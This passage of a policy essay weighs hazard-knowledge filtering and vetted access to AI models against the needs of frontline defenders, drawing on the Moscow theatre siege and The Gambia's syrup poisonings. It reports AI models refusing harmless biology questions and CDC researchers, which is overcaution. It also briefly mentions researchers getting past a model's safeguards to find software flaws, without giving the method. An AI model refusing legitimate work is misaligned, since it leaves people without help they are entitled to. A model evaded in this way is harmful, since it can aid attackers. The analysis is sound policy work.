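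Filtering would also limit a model less in software than in biology, because much of the missing information is in the program itself. O'Brien and colleagues had to give their filtered models a scientific abstract to supply what filtering had removed, and in software the code can do this. PHP's code is public, so a model that reasons well about programs can study it directly, even if it was never trained on articles about attacks.

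A developer could still apply a narrow filter that removes collections of malware and ready-made attack code but keeps most programming text. This would hurt malware analysts most, because they depend on recognising things that other people have seen before, whereas a capable model could infer much of the rest from general programming knowledge.

AI laboratories have mostly limited who can use their models' cyberattack abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on refusals, monitoring and restricted releases, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, rather than on the filters they have described for CBRN. So when a model doesn't help a defender with a security question, it has usually refused. The developer may grant access to a stronger model, but it is more likely to approve a large security company than a museum's only system administrator.

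## Vetted access and the people it leaves out

Vetted access gives restricted information or model abilities only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. A developer can use it to keep hazard knowledge from the public while still giving it to hospitals and security teams. Governments have restricted dangerous information this way for decades, on the principle that people should learn only what they need to know. During the 2002 Moscow theater siege, officials applying that principle did not tell medical workers which gas security forces had used on the hostages they were treating.

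### Moscow, October 2002

On the evening of 23 October, more than 40 Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre with over 900 people inside and rigged it with explosives. Sometime between 5 and 5:30 a.m. on the 26th, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium, and a few minutes later they stormed the building. About 130 hostages died. *Fentanyl and its derivatives* attributes 125 of the deaths to the gas.

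The FSB, the security service in charge of the operation, knew which gas it had used, but the ambulance crews and hospitals did not (European Court of Human Rights, *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, 2011). They had prepared for an explosion, so hospitals had brought in extra surgeons rather than toxicologists, and heavy vehicles parked nearby to clear rubble got in the way of the ambulances.

One paramedic, who had no drugs or equipment, rode to hospital on a city bus with 22 hostages and learned from a journalist on board that there had been gas. A doctor on another bus had ten ampoules of naloxone, the antidote to opioids, for 40 people. The hospital nearest the theatre had no naloxone until an official arrived with a plastic bag full of it. At 8:15, about three hours after the gas went in, a dispatcher was told to put more naloxone in the ambulances. Of the 60 deaths with a recorded time,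 24 occurred between 8:00 and 8:29.

Some medics told investigators that the missing information had made no difference. The victims showed the opioid toxidrome, which *Wartime toxicology* describes as pinpoint pupils, weak breathing and low body temperature. A few doctors recognised it on sight, but others took longer. According to *Fentanyls continue to replace heroin in the drug arena*, hospital doctors spent several hours trying various antidotes, and it took four days to identify the gas as a relative of the painkiller fentanyl. A doctor at the nearest hospital thought a warning would probably not have changed the treatment, but that the staff would have tried to get more breathing machines than the four they had. The rescue workers and soldiers who carried people out knew less than the doctors, and laid most of the unconscious hostages on their backs, where they could choke.

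The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had been entitled to storm the theatre and use the gas, but that the poorly prepared rescue violated the hostages' right to life. It found that the lack of information could have raised the death toll. The judges also called the official investigation manifestly incomplete. The FSB had never given investigators the formula of the gas, and officials had destroyed the crisis team's working papers. The court awarded the applicants about €1.25 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M*.

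The judges did not criticise the secrecy before the assault, since a leak could have ruined the operation, but they could not see why it continued once the gas was in the auditorium. The authorities then had at least 90 minutes to brief the medics and prepare the right medicine, but did neither.

### How older systems admit people

The United States keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that only approved people may handle. A newcomer goes through four steps.

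1. A laboratory registers with the government and appoints a responsible official.
2. That official applies on behalf of anyone with a "legitimate need" for access, in the words of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*.
3. The FBI searches its records for anything that legally bars the person. It also checks the responsible officials and private laboratories themselves, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*.
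4. The programme approves or refuses. Until it approves, the laboratory may not leave the person in a position even to pick up the material, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains.

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it denied access to 18 people in 2024. Failing the check probably keeps out fewer people than having no registered laboratory to apply through. The laboratory also pays most of the costs, which include secure rooms, records and the official's time. In 2003 the FBI could process about 1,200 applications a month. At that rate, checking America's roughly one million firefighters would take about 70 years.

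Select agent rules restrict access to the material but not to knowledge about it, so a doctor needs no approval to read about anthrax. Rules on chemical plants come closer to what AI developers are attempting, because they restrict information. Under a federal security programme that Congress let lapse in July 2023, people who needed to see a high-risk plant's security plans first had to take an online course on protecting such plans. A fire officer with a free afternoon could easily take the course, but it would be a serious obstacle for a crew already on its way to an emergency.

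The US Environmental Protection Agency uses supervised reading rooms to give the public access to the most sensitive part of companies' accident plans. This part estimates how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within reach. Visitors must show identification and can read the estimates for up to ten plants a month, free of charge. They may take notes but not make copies. State and local officials, including fire departments, can obtain the same estimates directly for official use. This serves responders better than the public, provided that their department requests the estimates before a leak.

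### Access to restricted AI models

In early April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a select group of companies its Mythos model to help them secure critical software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because attackers could misuse its hacking abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026). In June it gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone else.

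The museum's system administrator can benefit from Glasswing without joining it. If a partner finds a flaw in widely used software such as PHP and the software's developers fix it, every website that installs the update is safer. But no partner is likely to examine the museum's own ticketing form.

Other programmes admit smaller applicants. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply for whole teams. Anthropic set up a verification programme for security professionals that spring. Both companies have also offered to relax some safeguards for vetted biology researchers. An independent researcher is more likely to pass an identity check than to be admitted to an invitation-only group, though intentions are harder to prove than identity.

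All these programmes loosen refusals, so they can't help with a filtered model. Its developer would have to give vetted users a separate model or a restricted collection of documents.

### Tiers for answers and tiers for data

Before vetting users, a developer has to decide which knowledge to restrict. Marshall and colleagues, who measured how often models refuse harmless biology questions, propose three tiers. The narrowest covers knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers would remove this knowledge from training data and train models to refuse requests for it, perhaps with an exception for specially vetted biosecurity testers. The middle tier covers research methods with notable potential for misuse, which verified scientists could ask about. Everything else, including general questions about risky subjects, would be open to everyone.

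Under this scheme, a nurse would need no vetting to ask how to recognise or treat an infection, which is the simplest way to avoid leaving people out. But this depends on developers following the scheme's line between open and vetted questions, and some Claude models have refused many questions that fall in the open category.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the data used to train biological models. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly produced data and would leave older data as it is.

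| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of each use |
| 2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect and whether tests detect them | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how they spread and respond to treatment | Approval of each use |
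| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening before access |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a locked-down computer system that holds the data. They would send in their program to run there, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already analyse patients' records this way, in systems such as OpenSAFELY in England. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power, though, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it may require special computer clusters.

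Some of the proposed controls would suit an established laboratory much better than an outbreak team. The system might flag a scientist sent to an outbreak for logging in from an unexpected country. Recognising users by how they type and move the cursor takes months of recorded use, so a newcomer could not pass that check during an emergency. A company developing a diagnostic test might also need level 2 data that compares an ordinary virus with its variants.

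Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate several of these problems. They propose lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, guaranteeing researchers a quick decision and letting them appeal to a neutral body. They cite the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and applicants have little opportunity to appeal. They also want Congress to fund a shared research environment, because small laboratories could not afford their own.

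### GRAM, a model with removable knowledge

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps, so a developer would have to train two models to serve both the public and a vetted virology laboratory, which is extremely expensive for the largest models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible way to avoid this, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio.

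GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each restricted field. The model trains on ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, the training program freezes the general parameters and adjusts only the virology module. The model can still use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but what it learns about virology collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module from the public version and keep it for vetted users.

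One training run produces 2ⁿ versions of a model with *n* modules that can each be switched on or off. The researchers used four fields (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language), giving 16 versions. Filtering would take 16 training runs to produce the same set.

GRAM was tested at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering the same text out of the training data, without harming general performance. Retraining on a small amount of restricted text brought back about as little knowledge as it does in a filtered model. The gap between having a module on and having it off widened as the models grew.

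GRAM would remove one of filtering's worst drawbacks for defenders, the wait for a new model. An outbreak team could get the missing virology as soon as the developer approved it. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but not how well they answered a doctor's questions. Some hazardous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

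Each module also covers a broad subject, so a doctor who needs help recognising a rare virus would receive the whole virology module, including laboratory methods. The developer might therefore refuse access. A clinic that runs an open-weight model offline would gain nothing from vetted access if the developer deleted the modules before release.

### June 2026: everyone loses access

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

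The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American hospitals and security teams. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report, said the researchers had used only known flaws and code in which they had planted mistakes. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), that defenders need to use the latest models "in exactly this way". Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter, which Sy and Hudgins quote, saying that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The government may have had other reasons,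 as an unnamed source told the news site Semafor that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5.

Access came back in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
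| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide |

Ordinary users went without Fable 5 for almost 19 days, while the selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 14. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

How much defenders lost is uncertain. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. That supports its complaint that the order prevented little harm, but it also means that defenders doing this routine work had good alternatives. The loss was probably greater for the Glasswing partners, who used Mythos 5 for work that other models did less well.

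Some of the disruption to users continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests in ordinary coding and debugging. A programmer whose request is flagged still gets an answer, but from the weaker Opus 4.8.

### Who cannot get in

Checks on identity and purpose favour people who work for large institutions, hold a recognised licence and can wait for approval. Several kinds of defender lack at least one of these advantages.

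| Defender | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Volunteer firefighter | No professional licence, and a department with nobody to handle applications |
| Nurse or paramedic at a rural clinic | Medical services that admit only some professions, and no security staff to vouch for the clinic |
| Independent researcher or sole system administrator | No institution to confirm the purpose of the work |
| Foreign laboratory | Nationality rules, unfamiliar documents and decisions by another country's government |
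| Anyone who needs an answer within the hour | An approval process that takes days |

The last row can include people who would pass every check. Once a patient has stopped breathing, a toxicologist at a famous hospital who never applied for access is no better off than a volunteer. Many frontline responders will not have applied, because they don't expect to encounter a nerve agent.

A foreign laboratory can follow every rule and still lose access overnight, as Glasswing's international partners did in June, so it might reasonably prefer a weaker open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

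### Enrolling early, overriding the rules and delegating the checks

Institutions can enrol before an emergency. A hospital or fire department would apply once and then decide which of its staff may log in, much as a select agent laboratory nominates its own staff. A county or state could enrol all its volunteer departments together, so that no department needs its own administrator. Someone would still have to remove people who leave, and shared passwords would let unapproved people log in. Enrolled institutions would also lose access if a government withdrew the model itself.

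For people who haven't enrolled, a developer could provide an emergency override. Hospital record systems often have one, which lets a doctor open a restricted file at once and explain why afterwards. The government did something similar for select agents in 2003. While the FBI was still working through its first applications, people whose paperwork was complete got provisional access, according to the Federal Register. Those people had at least identified themselves, unlike a stranger claiming an emergency.

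An attacker can claim an emergency as easily as a doctor can. A developer could limit the damage by having the override unlock only information about recognition, treatment and protection, not production methods. It could also make the override depend on a publicly declared emergency, as in the proposal to lift data restrictions during an outbreak. A public declaration is hard to fake, but it comes too late for the first patients, as it would have in Goiânia.

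Delegated vetting leaves the checks to organisations that already know the applicants, such as medical licensing boards, universities or national health ministries. This can work at scale, as the licence checks for OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians show. A health ministry could also vouch for laboratories that an American company has never heard of. But the whole system is only as strict as its least careful organisation, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that bodies overseeing their own field may not be objective about its risks.

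A developer could give each poison centre a model with full knowledge of poisons, and the centre's specialists could use it to answer anyone who calls. Only the centres would need vetting, and there are so few of them that this would take days rather than decades. The volunteer firefighter, the rural nurse and the unprepared toxicologist would all get help without an account, though they might find the line busy.

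## Poisoned medicine in The Gambia, 2022: defenders with few specialists and few tools in their language

A poison centre can advise anyone with a telephone, but about half the world's countries have no such centre. In mid-2022, children in The Gambia, a West African country of about 2.4 million people, began dying of kidney failure after taking contaminated cough and cold syrups. Doctors at the main hospital suspected medicines in July, but identifying which ones took until October and required laboratories on two continents.

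### From the first cases to the worldwide alert

The poison was diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent found in antifreeze and brake fluid. Some manufacturers have used it in medicines because it is cheaper than the safe solvents it resembles. The body turns it into an acid that destroys kidney tissue. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* (Barrow, Bittaye and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 15 major poisoning outbreaks since 1937, when a contaminated medicine killed 107 people in the United States.

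The four Gambian syrups came from one Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals. A kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital noticed an unusual number of children who had almost stopped passing urine (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025, *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children*). The dates below come mainly from *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023), the report of the joint investigation by the CDC and the Gambian health ministry.

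| Date in 2022 | What happened | Days after the specialist's warning |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | The syrups enter the country | 35 days before |
| 26 July | The specialist warns the health ministry | 0 |
| 12 August | Hospitals have reported 37 cases and 30 deaths | 17 |
| 23 August | The ministry asks the CDC for help | 28 |
| 7 September | The ministry tells the public to stop using paracetamol syrups | 43 |
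| 16 September | It adds promethazine syrups, and the CDC team arrives | 52 |
| 29 September | The ministry has counted 78 cases and 66 deaths | 65 |
| 4 October | The ministry suspends all imports from Maiden | 70 |
| 5 October | The WHO issues a worldwide alert | 71 |

WHO Foundation's *When Children Began Dying of Kidney Failure, WHO Acted Fast* puts confirmation ten days after the ministry's call. That could be right if the ministry called in late September, since WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022) dates the report of the four products to that month. By then, two months had passed since the specialist's warning.

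### Doctors suspected medicines and officials suspected bacteria

The head of the hospital's children's unit later told a presidential task force that her team had linked the illness to certain medicines as early as July, according to *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, an investigation by the Gambian news outlet Malagen. "In the beginning, they did not believe us," another senior doctor told Malagen.

The bacterium *E. coli* was a plausible alternative explanation, because some strains cause kidney failure in children and floods that summer had contaminated drinking water. *Doctor Bittaye confirms AKI outbreak linked to paracetamol syrup* (Manneh, 2026) reports court testimony that the first analyses, in Senegal and Ghana, found bacteria linked to kidney injury. On 8 September the government still thought *E. coli* might be responsible, according to BusinessLIVE's *Gambia health authorities investigate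 child deaths linked to paracetamol syrup* (2022). Bizcommunity's *Dozens of child deaths prompt Gambia to suspend paracetamol syrup sales* reported that the medicines regulator said it had too little data for a general ban on paracetamol syrups.

Some of the evidence against *E. coli* as the cause was already in the hospital's records. Only one of the 56 children whose cases Bastani and colleagues analysed ever had bloody diarrhoea, a common sign of these infections. The infections also usually lower the number of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, but 23 of the 35 children tested had too many. Floods were a poor explanation too. When Bittaye and colleagues interviewed families in December, 10% of the sick children came from flooded areas, compared with 23% of the healthy children from the same villages.

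A filtered model could have pointed out the platelet counts, because they belong to ordinary medicine. Knowledge of poisons would have helped identify which medicines to suspect. The doctors suspected paracetamol, so the first public warning covered only paracetamol syrups, but none of the four contaminated products was a plain paracetamol syrup. Promethazine, which the families of 31 of the 63 sick children remembered giving, stayed in use for nine more days. Anyone who had thought of diethylene glycol in July would have suspected every syrup and asked the foreign laboratories to test for it.

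A capable model would very probably have suggested it. Contaminated paracetamol syrup had killed children in Nigeria in 1990 and in Haiti in 1995 and 1996, and the children in Nigeria had also had fever, vomited and stopped passing urine. But the hospital's own specialists had failed to persuade the ministry, and a chatbot's opinion might not have persuaded it either.

It's hard to say how many lives a faster answer would have saved. More than half of the 66 deaths were reported after 12 August, but some of those children had swallowed the syrup by then. The ministry firmly attributed only 56 cases and 22 deaths to the medicines, partly because many families couldn't remember what they had given their children. Bittaye and colleagues estimate that the syrups caused at least 60% of the cases.

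### Laboratories, antidotes and recalls

The Gambia depended on laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland for the measurements needed to confirm the suspicion. President Adama Barrow opened a national laboratory for testing food and medicines only in June 2026, almost four years later, allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) reported. Bittaye and colleagues write that routine blood chemistry tests also became available only after the outbreak. The teaching hospital must have had some, since it measured kidney function in 38 of the children, but clinics elsewhere probably had none.

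Treatment also required equipment and drugs. The drug fomepizole can stop the body from turning the solvent into acid, but it has to be given early, it is expensive, and few hospitals in poor countries stock it. Dialysis can temporarily replace failing kidneys, but all 15 Gambian children who received it died, perhaps because it started too late. Half of the children who died did so within six days after they stopped passing urine, so even a correct diagnosis on admission might not have saved them.

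Knowing that the syrups were poisoned didn't remove them all from circulation either. Cyprus Mail's *Gambia says it has not yet confirmed cough syrup as cause* (2022) reports that on 31 October an officer at the medicines regulator said the agency had not yet concluded that the syrups caused the deaths. Malagen reports that staff at the regulator owned or supervised private pharmacies, and that more than 7,000 bottles were still missing after the authorities had recovered 42,000. On 27 December a nurse gave one of the banned syrups to a four-year-old girl, who died on New Year's Day. Families have sued the manufacturer, the importer and the government. According to The Point's *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case* (2026), the case was nearing judgment in late July.

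### Countries without a poison centre

Only 47% of countries have a poison centre, according to a WHO count quoted in *Uncovering the Hidden Burden of Pharmaceutical Poisoning in High-Income and Low-Middle-Income Countries*, which names Africa among the regions most lacking them. Poorer countries are less likely to have one. *Epidemiology, risk factors, and strategies to prevent and manage poisonings*, a systematic review, found that in 2021 no low-income country had a centre and only 42% of lower-middle-income countries did. The low-income figure was soon out of date, because Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, opened a centre that year. The international goal set out in InforMEA's *Target A6* is for every country to have access to a poison centre by 2030.

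Even where a poison centre exists, its staff may lack the tools they need. In *Poison control in resource poor areas* (2024), several African centres reported trouble getting a toxicology database, computers and communications equipment. A network founded in 2018 links the continent's centres, and UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, has helped to run its meetings. WHO's *INTOX Network of Poisons Centres* describes a group of more than 200 specialists in over 75 countries who consult one another through a closed email list, so a hospital doctor outside the group would first have to find a member.

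Telephone advice is the most promising part of this, because most people in many poor countries can use a mobile phone. Thailand's centre advised on more than 29,000 poisonings in 2020 and helped to deliver antidotes. A good specialist at a Gambian centre might have recognised the pattern in July, and so might staff at an established centre abroad if someone had called them. Either would still have needed a laboratory to prove it.

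### Languages and connections

The free reference tools that American hazmat crews use were written for North America. The Emergency Response Guidebook comes out in English, French and Spanish, the main languages of the three countries that produce it, while CHEMM and REMM are in English. The International Chemical Safety Cards, which WHO produces with the International Labour Organization, are available in more languages but focus on chemicals in the workplace. Most of these tools work offline only if someone has first downloaded them over a good connection.

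English is The Gambia's official language, so its doctors can read them. The language barrier is between clinic staff and families. Most of the families that Bittaye and colleagues interviewed spoke Mandinka, Fula, Sarahuleh or Wolof, and the most common education among the guardians was Quranic schooling. Bastani and colleagues had to ask about medicines in local languages, and only 14 of 26 caregivers could name the maker of even one. A nurse could have used a model that worked well in Mandinka to explain a photographed label to a parent, or to ask which bottle the child had drunk from.

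General AI models are weakest in languages like those spoken in The Gambia, where defenders most need the help. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *Better to Ask in English*, found that GPT-3.5 answered health questions correctly about 18% less often in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but those three languages have vastly more text online than Mandinka does. OpenAI tested its two gpt-oss models on a general knowledge exam in 14 languages, and both did worst in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak. The exam didn't include any of the four Gambian languages. A developer who filters hazard knowledge out of English text may therefore leave a Mandinka speaker no worse off, since the model already had so little to offer in that language.

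Some defenders can't use a commercial model at all. OpenAI and Anthropic don't list China, Russia or Iran among the countries they serve, so a toxicologist in Tehran can't open an ordinary account. Even in listed countries, doctors may not have access to the medical versions. OpenEvidence and the free ChatGPT for Clinicians both check for American licences, which a doctor in Banjul doesn't have.

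### An AI safety net in Nairobi

The best evidence that a general model can help clinicians in a poorer country comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a test there of AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious error. The clinician had to look at the explanation before continuing, but could then ignore it.

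The researchers compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who didn't, covering 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These reductions are relative, so if 100 visits had contained a diagnostic error without the tool, about 84 would have contained one with it. The researchers found no clear difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. OpenAI took part in the study. Penda's managers had to coach staff to use the tool before it worked well.

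Treating fever in Nairobi is very different from responding to a mass poisoning. The results don't separate rare hazards from everyday illness. AI Consult also processed one patient's notes at a time, while the clue in The Gambia was that dozens of children were ill at once. The tool needed electronic records and a working connection too. Still, a tool that prompts every clinician to record which medicines a child has taken would have produced better data than interviews with grieving parents a month later.

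This kind of help can also mislead. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan AI advice on test cases and deliberately put errors in some of it (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Doctors who saw only sound advice scored about 85%, while those who saw the flawed advice scored about 73%, even though all of them had been trained to use AI critically. A filtered model that suggests a common infection when the patient has been poisoned would be giving the same kind of flawed advice, to a doctor with no toxicologist to call.

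### Offline models and the diseases next door

For a clinic with an unreliable connection, the practical choice is an open-weight model on a laptop. It costs nothing per question, keeps patients' records in the building and goes on working if a foreign company or government withdraws its service. But it needs electricity, a fairly good computer and someone to install it. An older model can still be useful. One trained in 2021 could have described the earlier poisonings in Nigeria and Haiti, although it couldn't have identified which bottles were contaminated in 2022.

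These are also the models for which researchers most often propose filtering out hazard knowledge, because attackers can download the same model that clinics use. A hospital in Boston can call a poison centre or use a commercial model when it finds a gap, but a clinic upriver from Banjul may have access to neither.

Supporters of filtering can fairly reply that a narrow filter wouldn't remove information about ordinary poisonings. Diethylene glycol, for example, is an adulterant, not a weapon, and the articles about it are in journals on children's medicine, kidney disease and drug safety. A narrow filter should leave them in, as it would text on chemical spills. The evidence from The Gambia suggests that such a filter would have done almost no harm there, and far less than the lack of a laboratory did.

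The reply is weaker for other hazards that are common in poor countries but rare in rich ones. Insecticides that block the same enzyme as sarin poison farm workers across Africa and Asia. Herders catch anthrax from their cattle, Madagascar has plague nearly every year, and Lassa fever, a viral disease that can cause severe bleeding, is endemic in parts of West Africa. An American developer may class text on all three infections as biothreat material, and a filter as broad as the strong one in *Deep Ignorance* would remove much of it. But Lassa fever is one of the first things a nurse in Sierra Leone should consider when a patient's fever doesn't respond to malaria drugs. Whether a filter is narrow therefore depends on where the patient lives, and a developer could check by asking clinicians in poor countries to review what it removes.

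## Whether experts lose little and frontline responders lose more

The cases so far suggest that experts lose little from hazard filtering and frontline responders lose more. Experts have the literature, colleagues, databases and the credentials that vetted access requires, while a frontline responder who meets a rare hazard has minutes to act and may not know what to look up. When Claude refused CDC researchers during the hantavirus outbreak, they could probably turn to two other AI models and the agency's own specialists. The doctors in Goiânia didn't know they were dealing with radiation, so they didn't know whom to ask.

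Counterfactual loss here means the drop in a person's chance of getting a right answer in time when general AI models lack hazard knowledge. The claim is that this loss is close to zero for experts and clearly larger for frontline responders.

Responders' lack of hazard knowledge does not by itself prove that they lose more than experts from filtering. A doctor who knows nothing about nerve agents loses nothing if a poison centre would have given the same answer just as fast, or if the doctor would never have asked a model. The claim also depends on whether AI improves inexperienced people's work more than experts'.

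### What emergency staff know about rare hazards

Emergency staff do badly in tests on these subjects. For *Chemical, biological and nerve gas attacks* (2025), Gyllencreutz Castellheim, Persson and colleagues gave multiple-choice tests to frontline staff at four hospitals in western Sweden and to medical students in their last two years. The 139 participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on biological agents, 45% on chemical agents and 25% on nerve gas. Guessing would have given 20%.

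Participants answered only about 12% of the questions on treating chemical injuries correctly. They could answer "do not know", which may explain why they scored lower than guessing would produce. A doctor who admits to not knowing is also likely to call someone for advice. All 35 doctors who took the nerve-gas test were anaesthetists, and 21 were senior consultants. They are experts at keeping patients breathing, yet they got only between 21% and 29% right on identifying nerve gas, protecting people from it and treating its victims. Only about 16% of the people invited took part, so the scores may not be typical.

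In *Perceived Disaster Preparedness and Willingness to Respond among Emergency Nurses*, emergency nurses in South Korea rated their own preparedness for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive agents at 2.54 out of 5, the lowest of 11 areas. They gave themselves 3.94 for ordinary emergency care. *Readiness for Radiological and Nuclear Events among Emergency Medical Personnel* (Dallas, Klein and colleagues, 2017) says that fear and lack of knowledge among medical staff could significantly affect how they treat contaminated patients.

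Comparisons between occupations only partly support the claim. *Knowledge and preparedness of healthcare providers towards bioterrorism* reports that doctors and nurses outscored paramedics on a bioterrorism test, but they also outscored a group of poison-centre and laboratory staff, whom most people would call specialists. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Chemical-Mass Casualty Incident Response Education Module (C-MCIREM)* found no clear difference between firefighters and hospital staff before training, though only five firefighters took part.

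Whether someone is an "expert" or a "frontline responder" depends more on the situation than on the person. A toxicologist who knows paracetamol thoroughly may be a beginner with plague. Doctors who use OpenEvidence often ask about fields other than their own.

Training can raise the scores without an AI model. The C-MCIREM course raised the median score of its 25 participants from 43 to 78. *Assessment of the effectiveness of a course in major chemical incidents* describes a pilot in Saudi Arabia in which the scores of 34 frontline staff, mostly paramedics, rose from 46% to 69%. A test taken after a course doesn't show how much a paramedic will remember if the first real case comes five years later.

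### Whether AI help favours beginners

In ordinary office work, AI often helps the least experienced people most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field study in which an AI assistant raised customer-service workers' productivity by 15% on average and by up to 30% for the less experienced. The assistant helped beginners answer customers more like the best workers did.

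The review also describes a telemarketing trial with the opposite result, in which an AI system filtered out uninterested customers before staff spoke to the rest. Skilled staff gained because they could concentrate on work that needed judgement, but less skilled staff slowed down because the remaining cases were harder. The review concludes that AI favours beginners when it helps people as they work, and experts when it takes over part of the work. A doctor who consults a model while treating a patient is getting the first kind of help. However, there are fewer good answers to copy for nerve-agent poisoning than for customer service.

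Other evidence is mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people without closing it. It also cites a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which AI mainly benefited experienced developers, with little sign of benefit for beginners. If security work resembles programming in this respect, a security specialist would lose more than a museum's system administrator when a model lacks knowledge of attacks.

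Time pressure may explain part of the disagreement. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI can even out differences in skill when people are short of time and favour experts when they aren't. Emergencies leave little time, so this finding supports the claim about frontline responders.

Their own experiment shows how hurried help can go wrong. They gave 20 professionals an AI coding agent and 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same measurements it then used to make predictions, so the program's apparent accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. Fifteen participants submitted a trained program, and 11 of those programs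 had this flaw. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Beginners delegated more than experts and struggled to judge the agent's work.

If a filtered model's list of possible causes left out insecticides, a toxicologist would probably notice, but a volunteer firefighter might not. The omission can therefore do more harm to the firefighter, who may end up worse off than with no model.

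*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) is the medical trial closest to this question. In it, 101 American generalist physicians worked through written cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better with the model than with conventional references, which a doctor would use if the model lacked the knowledge. This is good evidence that non-specialists can do worse on a specialist's question without AI.

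The gain was modest, partly because the physicians left out much of the good advice the model gave them. The trial included no specialists for comparison, and its cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so it can't show that frontline responders lose more than experts in an emergency.

Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems on their own. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Filtering would tend to add omissions, which are hard to spot because an incomplete answer can look like a complete one. Medical AI tools that search reference works made the fewest severe errors, so searching such works might prevent some of these omissions.

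### What experts can lose

Even experts who can find everything a model leaves out lose time looking for it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists about how much time AI saved them. They reported an average of nearly seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 40-hour week.

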